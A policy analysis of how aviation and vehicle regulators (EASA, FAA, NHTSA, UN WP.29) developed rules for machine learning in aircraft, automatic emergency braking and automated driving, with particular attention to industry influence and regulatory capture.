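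Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can apply it to a particular product through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant should deal with a novel question. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already doing this with several manufacturers and suppliers. So ideas from the joint reports could influence individual approvals well before there was a rule.

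The formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742, "will be based on" Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The task has four parts: a general framework for AI in aviation, the means of compliance with it, changes to the aviation rules that the EU AI Act singles out, and changes to other rules, such as those for aerodromes. EASA expected to amend seventeen regulations or regulatory frameworks, yet planned only a "light" impact assessment. That is an odd choice for so broad a task, and it made the public consultation more important.

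EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains the general specifications, with their means of compliance and guidance. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit innovation and efficiency. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to connect the specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The framework will have limited practical force until that happens.

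AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months, but EASA's comment tool lists a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after it opened. It is still unclear what EASA will change in response to the comments. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal in a status paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, but did not mention a second proposal or any outcome from the comments.

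In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the guidance and took comments until 12 August. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. In September EASA still described Issue 03 as a proposal.

### Signs of capture, and signs against it

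Six EASA officials and seven Daedalean employees wrote the second report, and each side supplied one of the two principal authors. This is about as close as an embedded regulator can get to a company. The contract gave Daedalean sole ownership of the copyright, so reproducing more than a short citation requires the company's written consent. This is strange for a text that fed into public guidance, even though the report disclaims any binding advice or promise of certification.

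Outsiders also saw less than the two parties did. The public version of the first report contained 104 of its 135 pages. The public version of the second lacked its appendix on graphics processors, the specialised chips that run many neural networks, until 23 January 2024. That was too late for people commenting on the draft of Issue 02, which EASA published in final form six weeks later. There may have been good commercial reasons for withholding material, but a rival company or an independent researcher would have had trouble checking whether EASA had drawn the right lessons from it.

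Several of the EASA co-authors later took important roles in the same field. Guillaume Soudain is the named author of Issue 02 and manages EASA's AI programme. The agenda for EASA's annual AI conference (EASA, 2025) lists Giovanni Cima as project manager for RMT.0742 and Jean-Marc Cluzeau as principal adviser to the director responsible for safety management. It is reasonable for an agency to give AI work to the few people who understand AI, but as a result, officials who developed an approach with a company were later responsible for turning it into guidance and a rule. The FDA's rule on deciding officials addresses this problem. Issue 02 would probably have passed the FDA's narrow test, since EASA's chief engineer, who was not a co-author, approved it.

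Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires policy to move away from the public interest, and none of this shows that EASA's policy did. The W-shaped process gives developers more work, and little in it is specific to Daedalean. Separating training data from test data, for example, is standard practice in machine learning. According to Cima and colleagues, a certification group led from a research institute in Toulouse published compatible findings a year after the first report. EASA's later partners also had different products. At the 2025 conference, for instance, Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model.

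The strongest evidence against capture is that EASA set limits that Daedalean, which wants to sell a fully autonomous autopilot, would hardly have chosen. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially refuse any machine-learning component that contains items at assurance levels A or B, the two most critical. For unsupervised learning, where the training data carry no labels, it will accept only level D. Developers may not claim a lower level for an item inside a machine-learning component, though they sometimes can in conventional systems. The 2025 proposal also bars systems from learning in flight. However, EASA says it will revisit the limit on criticality as experience grows, and whoever supplies that experience will have some influence over when that limit changes.

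A subtler risk is that the first examples narrowed what EASA thought to ask about. Both of Daedalean's products used cameras, supervised learning and a network that stays fixed after training. Issue 01 and Issue 02 fit systems like that best. EASA has since broadened its sources. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, showed company partnerships, research projects, first applications and standards committees feeding into the guidance. Most of these sources still represent people who build or buy the systems.

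Pilots have been among the more critical outsiders. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against any framework that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This conflicts with Level 2, which allows a supervised system to choose and carry out actions. The conflict may not matter in practice for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

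The association also considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. EASA asks for explanations suited to each user, but it accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and lets them manage the remaining risk in other ways. The pilots' request for understandable systems has a clear public benefit, though a strict version might rule out most neural networks. Their other requests have more to do with their interests as workers. They want manufacturers to get pilots' collective consent before using their data, and to compensate them for its commercial value.

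It is too early to say that any of these requests has been refused. Flight-school managers, at least, seem to have little to object to. They wanted AI to explain why it marks a student's answer wrong, and Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* found that EASA's proposed requirements on explanation closely matched that request.

### The committee that includes everyone

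The joint committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, has a much wider membership of companies, authorities and universities. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists chairs from Airbus and Thales and a secretary from an equipment supplier. Regulators take part but hold none of the listed leadership posts, unlike on the DO-178B committee. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, the group wants authorities to recognise its standard as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178.

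The draft standard has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because two bodies will publish it. It too uses a W-shaped process, along with EASA's idea of learning assurance, which means planned activities that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The committee may not have copied these from EASA and Daedalean, since the groups worked in parallel and the committee also drew on other sources, including a standard for self-driving vehicles. But EASA arrived with a worked-out process and its own vocabulary, which put it in a good position to influence the committee's text.

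The committee presented its progress to the FAA in August 2025. According to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first edition of the standard covers only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C because the members could not agree on how to handle levels A and B. EASA's guidance has the same limit for aircraft, but for air traffic control the draft allows machine learning one level higher than EASA accepted in Issue 02. A company could therefore follow the standard in full and still exceed EASA's limit.

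The draft leaves out human factors and information security, which separate subgroups are studying. This makes the first edition more manageable but excludes much of what worries pilots. Meeting every objective in ED-324 would not show whether a tired crew will notice that an AI system is wrong, because that is a human-factors question.

SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then ran its own 45-day consultation from August, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE moved it to the third quarter in its annual report, and by late October 2026 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. If the committee meets that date, its first standard will have taken seven and a half years. DO-178C took just under seven, though its committee was revising an earlier version.

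### EASA wants it sooner, the FAA wants something else

Officials from both agencies sit on the committee, and both agencies object to its draft. This is reassuring in that taking part evidently has not obliged them to accept the committee's work. It also shows that a committee may save little time when its regulators disagree.

EASA mostly worries about timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it needs the standard in time for rulemaking task RMT.0742, which has to respond to the EU AI Act. EASA has also set conditions for recognising the standard: it must keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, address the full life of a machine-learning component, and reflect practice across a wide range of companies. EASA presumably understands the importance of the last condition because its own guidance started from one company's products.

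Because of the delay, the committee was still working through comments on the draft of ED-324 when EASA's November 2025 proposal referred to it, according to EUROCAE. People responding to the proposal were therefore being asked about a framework that relied partly on a text that might change after they replied.

The FAA's objection goes deeper. It thinks that the draft pays too much attention to how developers build a model and not enough to the finished model. In meetings with industry, FAA staff have described six things that they want to know about a trained model:

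- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- what it does both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
- how much statistical confidence the developer has in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

An applicant would have to turn these into specific requirements and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. A well-kept record of the training process would not be enough. For the landing system, the evidence might show how far its estimate of the runway's position shifts when a shadow falls across the tarmac.

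The FAA has a good point, which resembles Rushby's puzzle about why more checks should produce a particular failure rate. Engineers can often measure a neural network's errors directly, so it would be strange to rely mainly on paperwork about how they trained it. But those measurements are reliable only if the test data are representative, and one of the few ways to find that out is to examine how the developer collected the data. The two sides may be closer than the argument suggests, since the committee also describes its approach in its slides as "performance-based", with requirements for performance and data quality at the system level. However, the committee also says there that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which fits poorly with the FAA's interest in expected error.

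### One company at a time

Until it has a standard it finds acceptable, the FAA is using issue papers, which record how the agency and an applicant will resolve a novel certification question on a particular project. The FAA's main example in machine learning is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The original method needed heavy computation, and Collins replaced it with a small neural network.

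Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the approval process. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, whose advice the pilot can always ignore. It sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Being only one component of a larger system did not reduce the usual assurance requirements for the network.

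This gave the FAA experience with a real product at very little risk, and it was quicker than waiting for the committee. The function was also an unusually easy case because a conventional algorithm already calculates the answer, so engineers can presumably compare the network's output with it on as many inputs as they like. They have no such algorithm for checking whether a network has correctly identified a runway in a blurry camera image.

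Issue papers raise some concerns similar to those about EASA and Daedalean. The FAA negotiates with one company, and outsiders normally have no chance to comment before the two agree. The first applicant helps to decide what counts as good evidence, and the FAA may well expect similar evidence from the next one. This arrangement is hardest on small companies, which have to negotiate without knowing everything that earlier applicants offered. A published standard would at least let everyone read the same requirements.

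Bezzecchi and colleagues want the FAA and EASA to accept a common standard and run joint pilot projects, because manufacturers may otherwise have to certify the same system twice. They argue that the extra cost could keep useful safety technology off aircraft. The argument is plausible, though three manufacturers' engineers could be expected to make it. For now, the disagreement between the agencies has some value, because they have found different faults in the same draft, which would have been less likely if they had settled on a shared text in 2020.

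Nobody can yet say whether any of these approaches makes flying safer, because machine learning has hardly any record in certified aircraft systems. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA's first approvals might be for software that warns crews they are about to overrun a runway, followed by systems that detect nearby aircraft. EASA and Daedalean used the detection of nearby aircraft as their example in 2021.

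## Automatic emergency braking: a voluntary agreement before a US rule

American carmakers certify their own cars, whereas aircraft makers need approval from the FAA or EASA before they can sell a new system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards but does not approve individual car designs. If no standard covers a feature, carmakers can sell it as an expensive extra or leave it out. In 2015 no standard covered automatic emergency braking (AEB), which uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect a likely crash, warns the driver, and brakes by itself if the driver does too little. Subaru sold it on the Impreza as part of a $2,895 package (Lowy, *Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking*, 2016).

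NHTSA wanted automatic emergency braking (AEB) in every new car, and it chose to negotiate a voluntary commitment from carmakers rather than start writing a rule. It worked with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Insurers had their own reason to want the technology, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims.

### Bargaining over the terms

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS called on carmakers to form a working group. Ten companies had already agreed in principle to make AEB standard, but the details and timetable were still unsettled when the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the deal. Sixteen carmakers, two of their trade associations and the Canadian regulator joined the talks, but consumer groups did not. In its Federal Register account (2017), NHTSA mentions one separate meeting with consumer groups, on 29 January 2016, about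 seven weeks before the final announcement.

NHTSA's minutes of the talks record some of the bargaining. According to Associated Press' *What We Know about talks on car automatic braking systems* (2016), carmakers wanted a system to qualify if it slowed the car by as little as 5 mph before impact. By November the group was also discussing letting each company leave AEB off 5% of its vehicles. In December some carmakers said they could not equip the other 95% until the model year starting in September 2025. NHTSA and IIHS replied that this was "too late for this effort to be seen as a serious effort", and the group asked companies about September 2022 instead.

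Carmakers did not get the date they wanted, but they did get the 5% exemption and a version of the 5 mph threshold. NHTSA came close to co-writing the agreement. In its letter of acceptance, Fiat Chrysler thanked NHTSA and IIHS for their "vision and guidance" and confirmed, "per your instructions", that it planned to conform.

### What twenty carmakers promised

On 17 March 2016 NHTSA and IIHS announced commitments from 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market. Each company made its promise separately, in nearly identical words. The main terms, which Beuse filed in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2016), were these:

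- **Warning.** The car must alert the driver at least 2.4 seconds before a collision if the car ahead is braking, and at least 2.0 seconds before if it is merely slower. NHTSA's test procedure also included a stopped car, but the commitment left that test out.
- **Braking.** IIHS already had a track test in which a car approaches a stationary target at 12 and 24 mph (the press release gives 25). Over five runs, the system must cut the speed by an average of more than 10 mph in either test, or more than 5 mph in both.
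- **Coverage.** From September 2022, 95% of a company's vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded must have AEB as standard. Cars with manual gearboxes could wait until 2024 and vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds until 2025. Police cars and models due for redesign or retirement did not have to count.
- **Reporting.** Each company would publish its share every year until it met the target.

A car could pass the braking test and still hit the car in front. But slowing from 24 to 14 mph removes about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. IIHS (2016) expected systems that met this standard to cut rear-end crashes by 40%.

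NHTSA estimated that the commitment would make AEB standard three years sooner than a formal rule, which it thought could not realistically apply before 2025. IIHS calculated that making AEB standard three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

### The consumer groups' objection

In January 2016, while the talks were still going on, three consumer advocates' organisations petitioned NHTSA to write a rule. In a follow-up letter in May, the Center for Auto Safety (2016), Consumer Watchdog and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, explained what was wrong with the commitment. Companies could abandon it whenever they liked, without telling anyone. NHTSA would not test cars for compliance, and a company whose brakes fell short would not have to recall them. (Critics can make the same objection to voluntary commitments by AI companies.)

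The advocates also thought the thresholds were far too low. Honda was already selling cars that could stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary vehicle, and Europe's consumer rating programme tested for a full stop from about 43 mph. They feared that for a decade carmakers would have no incentive to improve their systems beyond the agreed minimum. The commitment gave carmakers more than six years, longer than the "three to four years" that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had recently said rulemaking takes.

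NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017, about eight months after its legal deadline. It argued that research, rulemaking and time for carmakers to comply often take six to ten years in total, so Foxx's figure covered only part of the process. It also expected the commitment, together with its own safety ratings and those of private organisations, to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. NHTSA added that a formal standard might hold back software that was changing quickly, and that it could still write one later if necessary.

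The expectation of similar benefits is the weakest part of this answer. NHTSA put the burden of proof on the petitioners, who "did not make any showing to the contrary", even though only a full rulemaking would have required the agency to analyse the alternatives in detail.

### What happened in the showrooms

AEB spread quickly. PARTS's *2021 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance (ADAS) Systems* (2022) provides the figures up to 2020. PARTS is a research partnership between the government and carmakers, and its data cover only participating companies. Collision Repair Mag reported the 2023 figure from a later PARTS study with a different set of vehicles.

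| Model year | Share of new vehicles with AEB |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 5% |
| 2016 | 14% |
| 2017 | 36% |
| 2020 | 74% |
| 2023 | 94% |

All 20 companies reported meeting the target for lighter vehicles by the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that they had met the final target too. The consumer groups were right that nobody could enforce the promise, but the companies met the headline targets without enforcement. Annual reports naming each company probably helped, as did the possibility of a rule. However, the companies certified their own systems' performance.

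It is less clear how much of this the commitment caused. Some companies were adopting automatic emergency braking anyway, and IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) counted ten that had passed 95% at least two years before the deadline. Lane departure warning, which the commitment did not cover, was also among the three most common driver-assistance features on 2023 models.

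The slower companies are better evidence that the pledge mattered. In 2020, five carmakers still fitted AEB to less than half of their vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023), General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the last year before the deadline, and Porsche from 70% to 96%. Several such jumps at once suggest that the companies were trying to meet the deadline, although cheaper sensors or new models could explain a single jump.

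The commitment was weaker for heavier vehicles. Its target for them applied to a company's whole production, so a carmaker could meet it with mostly lighter cars. In 2023 General Motors already met that target while fitting AEB to only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. This was a serious gap in the drafting because heavy pickups are particularly dangerous to other road users.

### What happened on the road

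The best measurement of AEB's effect comes from a PARTS study completed in January 2025, which linked carmakers' equipment data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. PARTS (2025) found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, more than IIHS had predicted in 2016. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

This improvement counts against the fear that a low minimum would stop the technology from advancing. Carmakers kept improving their systems even though the minimum didn't change, partly because IIHS kept making its ratings harder. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019, later extended it to night-time, and replaced the original vehicle test in 2024 with one run at higher speeds.

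The results were much weaker for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Systems with pedestrian detection reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 9%. Rear-end crashes are very common but rarely fatal. Lowy gave annual US figures of about 1.7 million crashes, 400,000 injuries and just over 200 deaths. Halving these crashes therefore prevents many injuries and repair bills but has little effect on total road deaths.

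### The 2024 rule

Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in November 2021. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), and most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports the rule's main requirements and NHTSA's estimate that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

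| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by more than 10 mph in a test at 12 or 24 mph, or by more than 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Highest speed at which brakes must engage | 24 mph at most | 90 mph for a vehicle, 45 mph for a pedestrian |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect and avoid them in a range of tests |
| Darkness | No requirement | Detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight |
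| Coverage | 95% of a company's production, with exemptions | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |

NHTSA kept almost none of the 2016 thresholds and started again with a much stricter standard. In aviation, by contrast, committees' texts became the accepted route to approval. IIHS had helped negotiate the 2016 terms but did not defend them, and had petitioned NHTSA to require pedestrian detection that works in the dark.

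The higher speeds make the engineering considerably harder. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 7 metres to stop from 24 mph and about 45 metres from 62 mph. The system therefore has to decide whether to brake when the obstacle is much farther away and a stopped car is harder to tell from something harmless. If the system waits too long, the car hits the obstacle, but if it brakes unnecessarily on a motorway, the driver behind may hit the car.

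In June 2024 several manufacturers and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. That November NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected most of the other requests. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would annoy drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. The association challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

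On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The public will have 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. The agency also asked for evidence on unnecessary braking and on whether the standard is practicable. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

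Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter standards, called the extension "an unnecessary delay", as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The group found the decision especially odd because the same department was hurrying to allow self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

### An early start or a long delay?

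NHTSA's estimate of three years saved looks plausible given what happened later. The 2029 deadline falls almost eight years after Congress ordered the rule. If NHTSA had granted the January 2016 petition and taken equally long, the rule would have applied from late 2023, a little over a year after the commitment's deadline. With the proposed extension of the 2029 deadline, the same calculation gives late 2025, a saving of about three years.

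Heavy trucks, which the 2016 commitment did not cover, provide a rough comparison. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to start a rulemaking on AEB for them, and in 2017 it listed that work as a higher priority than a rule for cars. It did not publish a proposal until June 2023.

The consumer groups could fairly answer that a 2016 rule for cars would have been easier. Carmakers were already selling the technology, so NHTSA would not have had to prove it was feasible. A modest rule might have needed less lead time than FMVSS 127, in which case the commitment saved little time.

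But a modest rule would also have differed in scope. The 2016 petition named three technologies for crashes with vehicles ahead and did not include pedestrian detection. NHTSA might have finished such a standard around 2020 and then felt little urgency about replacing it. The commitment can have delayed a stronger rule only if NHTSA would otherwise have written one before Congress told it to.

There is some evidence that the voluntary commitment delayed a rule. NHTSA cited it as a reason to deny the petition and spend its time on other rules. Carmakers had not made this a condition of the commitment, at least in writing, since each letter said that NHTSA remained free to pursue other initiatives. Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, is therefore hard to show here, because NHTSA seems to have decided on its own to treat a promise as a substitute for a rule.

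Better evidence could settle much of this. PARTS could compare how fast each company adopted AEB with how fast it adopted features that no company had promised. If AEB spread faster than those features mainly among the slower companies as the deadline approached, the commitment deserves the credit. NHTSA's internal records from 2016 to 2021 would show whether staff were preparing a rule, what speeds they were considering, and whether they dropped it because of the commitment.

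Researchers could also estimate how many deaths result from any delay by comparing deaths, especially of pedestrians at night, between cars that would pass FMVSS 127 and cars that meet only the 2016 terms. On NHTSA's figures, each year of delay eventually leads to about 360 more deaths, minus those that carmakers prevent by improving their systems voluntarily.

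## Automated driving: manufacturers and regulators in the UN working groups

NHTSA set up the talks on automatic braking to get one deal from carmakers in one country. Rules for self-driving cars have come from a permanent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). It is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but the US, China and Japan all take part. It dates from 1952 and meets three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*.

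Companies take part in WP.29, a committee of governments, but only the governments vote. This reverses the arrangement in aviation, where officials joined committees made up mostly of company engineers.

### Who drafts and who votes

WP.29 leaves the technical work to six working parties. GRVA, the working party for automated and connected vehicles, dates from June 2018. It gives the drafting to informal working groups, where companies have their best chance to influence a text. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, which leads the US delegation, describes the drafting as a collaboration between governments, the car industry, standards organisations and others.

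OICA represents carmakers worldwide, and CLEPA represents European parts suppliers. Both attend meetings, submit papers and send engineers to the informal groups. In a joint paper in spring 2026, for example, they argued that sudden braking was too sensitive a trigger for storing crash data from heavy vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues the groups' documents, lists the paper. Public-interest participants can submit papers too, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, does so often.

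*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) compares the two treaties under which the groups' work becomes rules. The 1958 Agreement covers the EU, Japan, South Korea and others that use type approval, in which a public authority approves a design before the company can sell it. A UN Regulation under this treaty binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 Agreement also includes the US, China and Canada. It produces global technical regulations, which are templates that each government can choose whether to turn into law.

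### From two working groups to two regulations

In 2019 WP.29 adopted a framework document on automated vehicles, and GRVA divided the work between two informal groups. FRAV worked on functional requirements (what an automated car must be able to do), and VMAD worked on how to check that a car meets them. By 2022 both had produced guideline documents, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). They later combined their guidelines, and a single informal group turned the result into legal text.

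Much of the early work was kept. The topics FRAV covered became the requirements for driving and for dealing with the person in the car. VMAD's audits, several kinds of test and monitoring on the road became the assessment method. Some leftover items from the combined guidelines were put on a list for later. In this respect, the work resembles DO-178 much more than the 2016 braking commitment, whose thresholds NHTSA later dropped.

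GRVA approved the drafts in January 2026, and WP.29 adopted them on 24 June, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The two texts were nearly parallel, and each had its own vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the 1958 committee adopted a UN Regulation, now No. 185, along with 92 amendments that adapt older rules to automated driving. The 1998 committee established Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

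Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation was binding anywhere by early December 2026. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no such date. Governments in the 1998 Agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting some or all of it, but they can decline if they explain why in writing.

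### How an authority would assess a cut-in

Both texts cover systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over. They require the manufacturer to submit a safety case and contain few fixed tests with a pass mark. The DO-178C committee had considered requiring a safety case and decided against it.

Suppose a company wants approval for a system that drives on motorways. One situation it must handle is a cut-in. The car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when a van doing 72 km/h (20 metres per second) moves into its lane. The assessment would go roughly like this:

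1. **Safety management system.** The company shows how it finds hazards, who is responsible for safety decisions and how it checks software updates. The authority audits this system. An auditor might ask what happens inside the company when a test driver reports late braking.
2. **Safety case.** The company defines where the system may operate, including the roads, speeds and weather. It then claims that the system handles cut-ins safely under those conditions, and gives its reasons and evidence.
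3. **Testing.** In simulation, engineers can run thousands of cut-ins with different gaps, speeds and road surfaces. Track tests repeat some of them with a real car and a dummy target. Driving on public roads helps to show whether real vans behave like the simulated ones. The company must also show that its simulation is credible.
4. **Assessment.** The authority reviews the safety case and can run confirmatory tests of its own. It might choose a cut-in in heavy rain, at the edge of the conditions that the company declared.
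5. **In-service reporting.** After launch, the company monitors its cars and reports serious events to the authority. A storage system in each car records data that can help to explain a crash.

The general standard is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". One way to apply this is to model such a driver. If the driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared, while the van holds its speed, the gap needed to avoid a crash is:

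gap = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the difference in speed, 10 metres per second. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds needs about 19 metres, and one who reacts in 0.8 seconds needs about 15 metres. If the van cuts in 17 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the system has done no worse than a human if the standard is the slower driver, but it has failed if the standard is the quicker one.

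A company could also base its argument on how careful drivers behave. They often notice a van drifting towards their lane and ease off before it crosses the line, so they rarely need to brake hard. A system that did the same might avoid the crash at either reaction time. The regulation does not settle which comparison to use.

### The safety level that nobody can measure yet

Carmakers and consumer advocates both criticized this standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which had challenged the US braking rule in court, told NHTSA that the human-driver comparison has no objective baseline. It wanted measurable criteria for particular scenarios and, until researchers develop them, a standard based only on the absence of unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison foundational but not enough by itself. It wanted criteria that companies could certify against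 and NHTSA could enforce.

The critics make similar complaints but reach different conclusions. The human driver at least gives them something to compare a system with. If that comparison were dropped before anyone had agreed on numbers, a regulator would be left with "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure.

Governments kept the comparison with human drivers but left the method to manufacturers. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A July revision, listed in the same document, adds that no single approach is presumed better. It also says that manufacturers should take national differences into account and choose and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

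This is defensible while the science is unsettled, but it gives companies a lot of freedom. The company that picks the reaction time in the cut-in example partly sets the standard it has to meet. An authority can reject a weak choice only if its staff understand driver models well enough to challenge it. The Alliance told NHTSA that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the text envisages. The Alliance had an interest in making this claim because it was arguing against review before launch, but if the claim is right, the method depends heavily on the companies' judgement.

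### "Shall not cause collisions"

The draft also said that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objected that no driving system can meet this requirement, because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. It asked NHTSA to rewrite the clause in terms of unreasonable risk in any American version.

The carmakers' objection is partly mistaken, because a car that cannot stop when a van cuts in too closely has been in a collision without necessarily causing it. But cause is often shared, and the carmakers were right that the newer wording sounds more absolute than the 2019 framework document, which ruled out only accidents that were "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

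In the spring, SAE proposed a way to make the collision clause usable without removing it. If a car crashed during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Crashes after launch would go through the reporting system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises changes to numbering, fallback manoeuvres and data recording, and does not mention a change to the collision clause.

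### What companies must report

Industry and public bodies wanted opposite things from the reporting requirements. The Alliance thought the reporting thresholds were too broad. It argued that "medical attention" for an injury might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor might leave an automated car needing a tow. It preferred the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made a milder request for feasible and proportionate reporting.

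Consumer Reports wanted more information in each report, including whether the car had left its permitted conditions and whether a remote operator had helped. It also asked for the number of miles driven with the system on. Without the mileage, a system with ten crashes in a million miles looks the same as one with ten in a hundred million. The AAMVA (2026), which represents state and provincial vehicle administrators in North America, wanted independent review of safety cases, published summaries of them and an international database of incidents.

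The adopted rules require monitoring and reporting, so the industry did not block that duty. The debate has since moved to the guidance on which problems count. In May, SAE proposed treating a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports doing so. This would keep trivial faults out of the system, which would help regulators as well as companies, since too many reports can make the important ones hard to find. The manufacturer would usually do the analysis that decides whether a problem is serious.

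Most of the outsiders' requests should not be counted as refusals by WP.29. Consumer Reports was mainly telling NHTSA what it wanted in a future American framework. So far, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027, which falls well short of the enforceable standards Consumer Reports wanted.

Timing was a bigger problem for American groups without a seat in Geneva. NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period on 23 January 2026, the last day of the GRVA meeting that approved the draft. By then, governments and industry had spent years negotiating the text, and the informal group accepted only minor amendments afterwards.

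### How a safety group changed one word

ETSC did have a seat, and used it to work with governments. The rules specify how a car can tell that a person is ready to take over. One sign was originally that the person had looked at "a" driving task relevant area. ETSC, the Netherlands, the UK and Canada proposed changing "a" to "the" and adding guidance. The guidance explained that this area could include the windscreen, mirrors, windows and instruments, and that some situations might require a look at more than one. The informal group accepted the change before the June vote.

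Handing control back to a distracted person is one of the more dangerous things an automated car does. In September, ETSC joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in submitting eight more changes to the handover rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One would require the car to stop any film it was showing as soon as the handover began. Another would require the car to bring itself to a safe state if the person had still not engaged when time ran out. The group has not decided on these proposals, which are for the next round of amendments.

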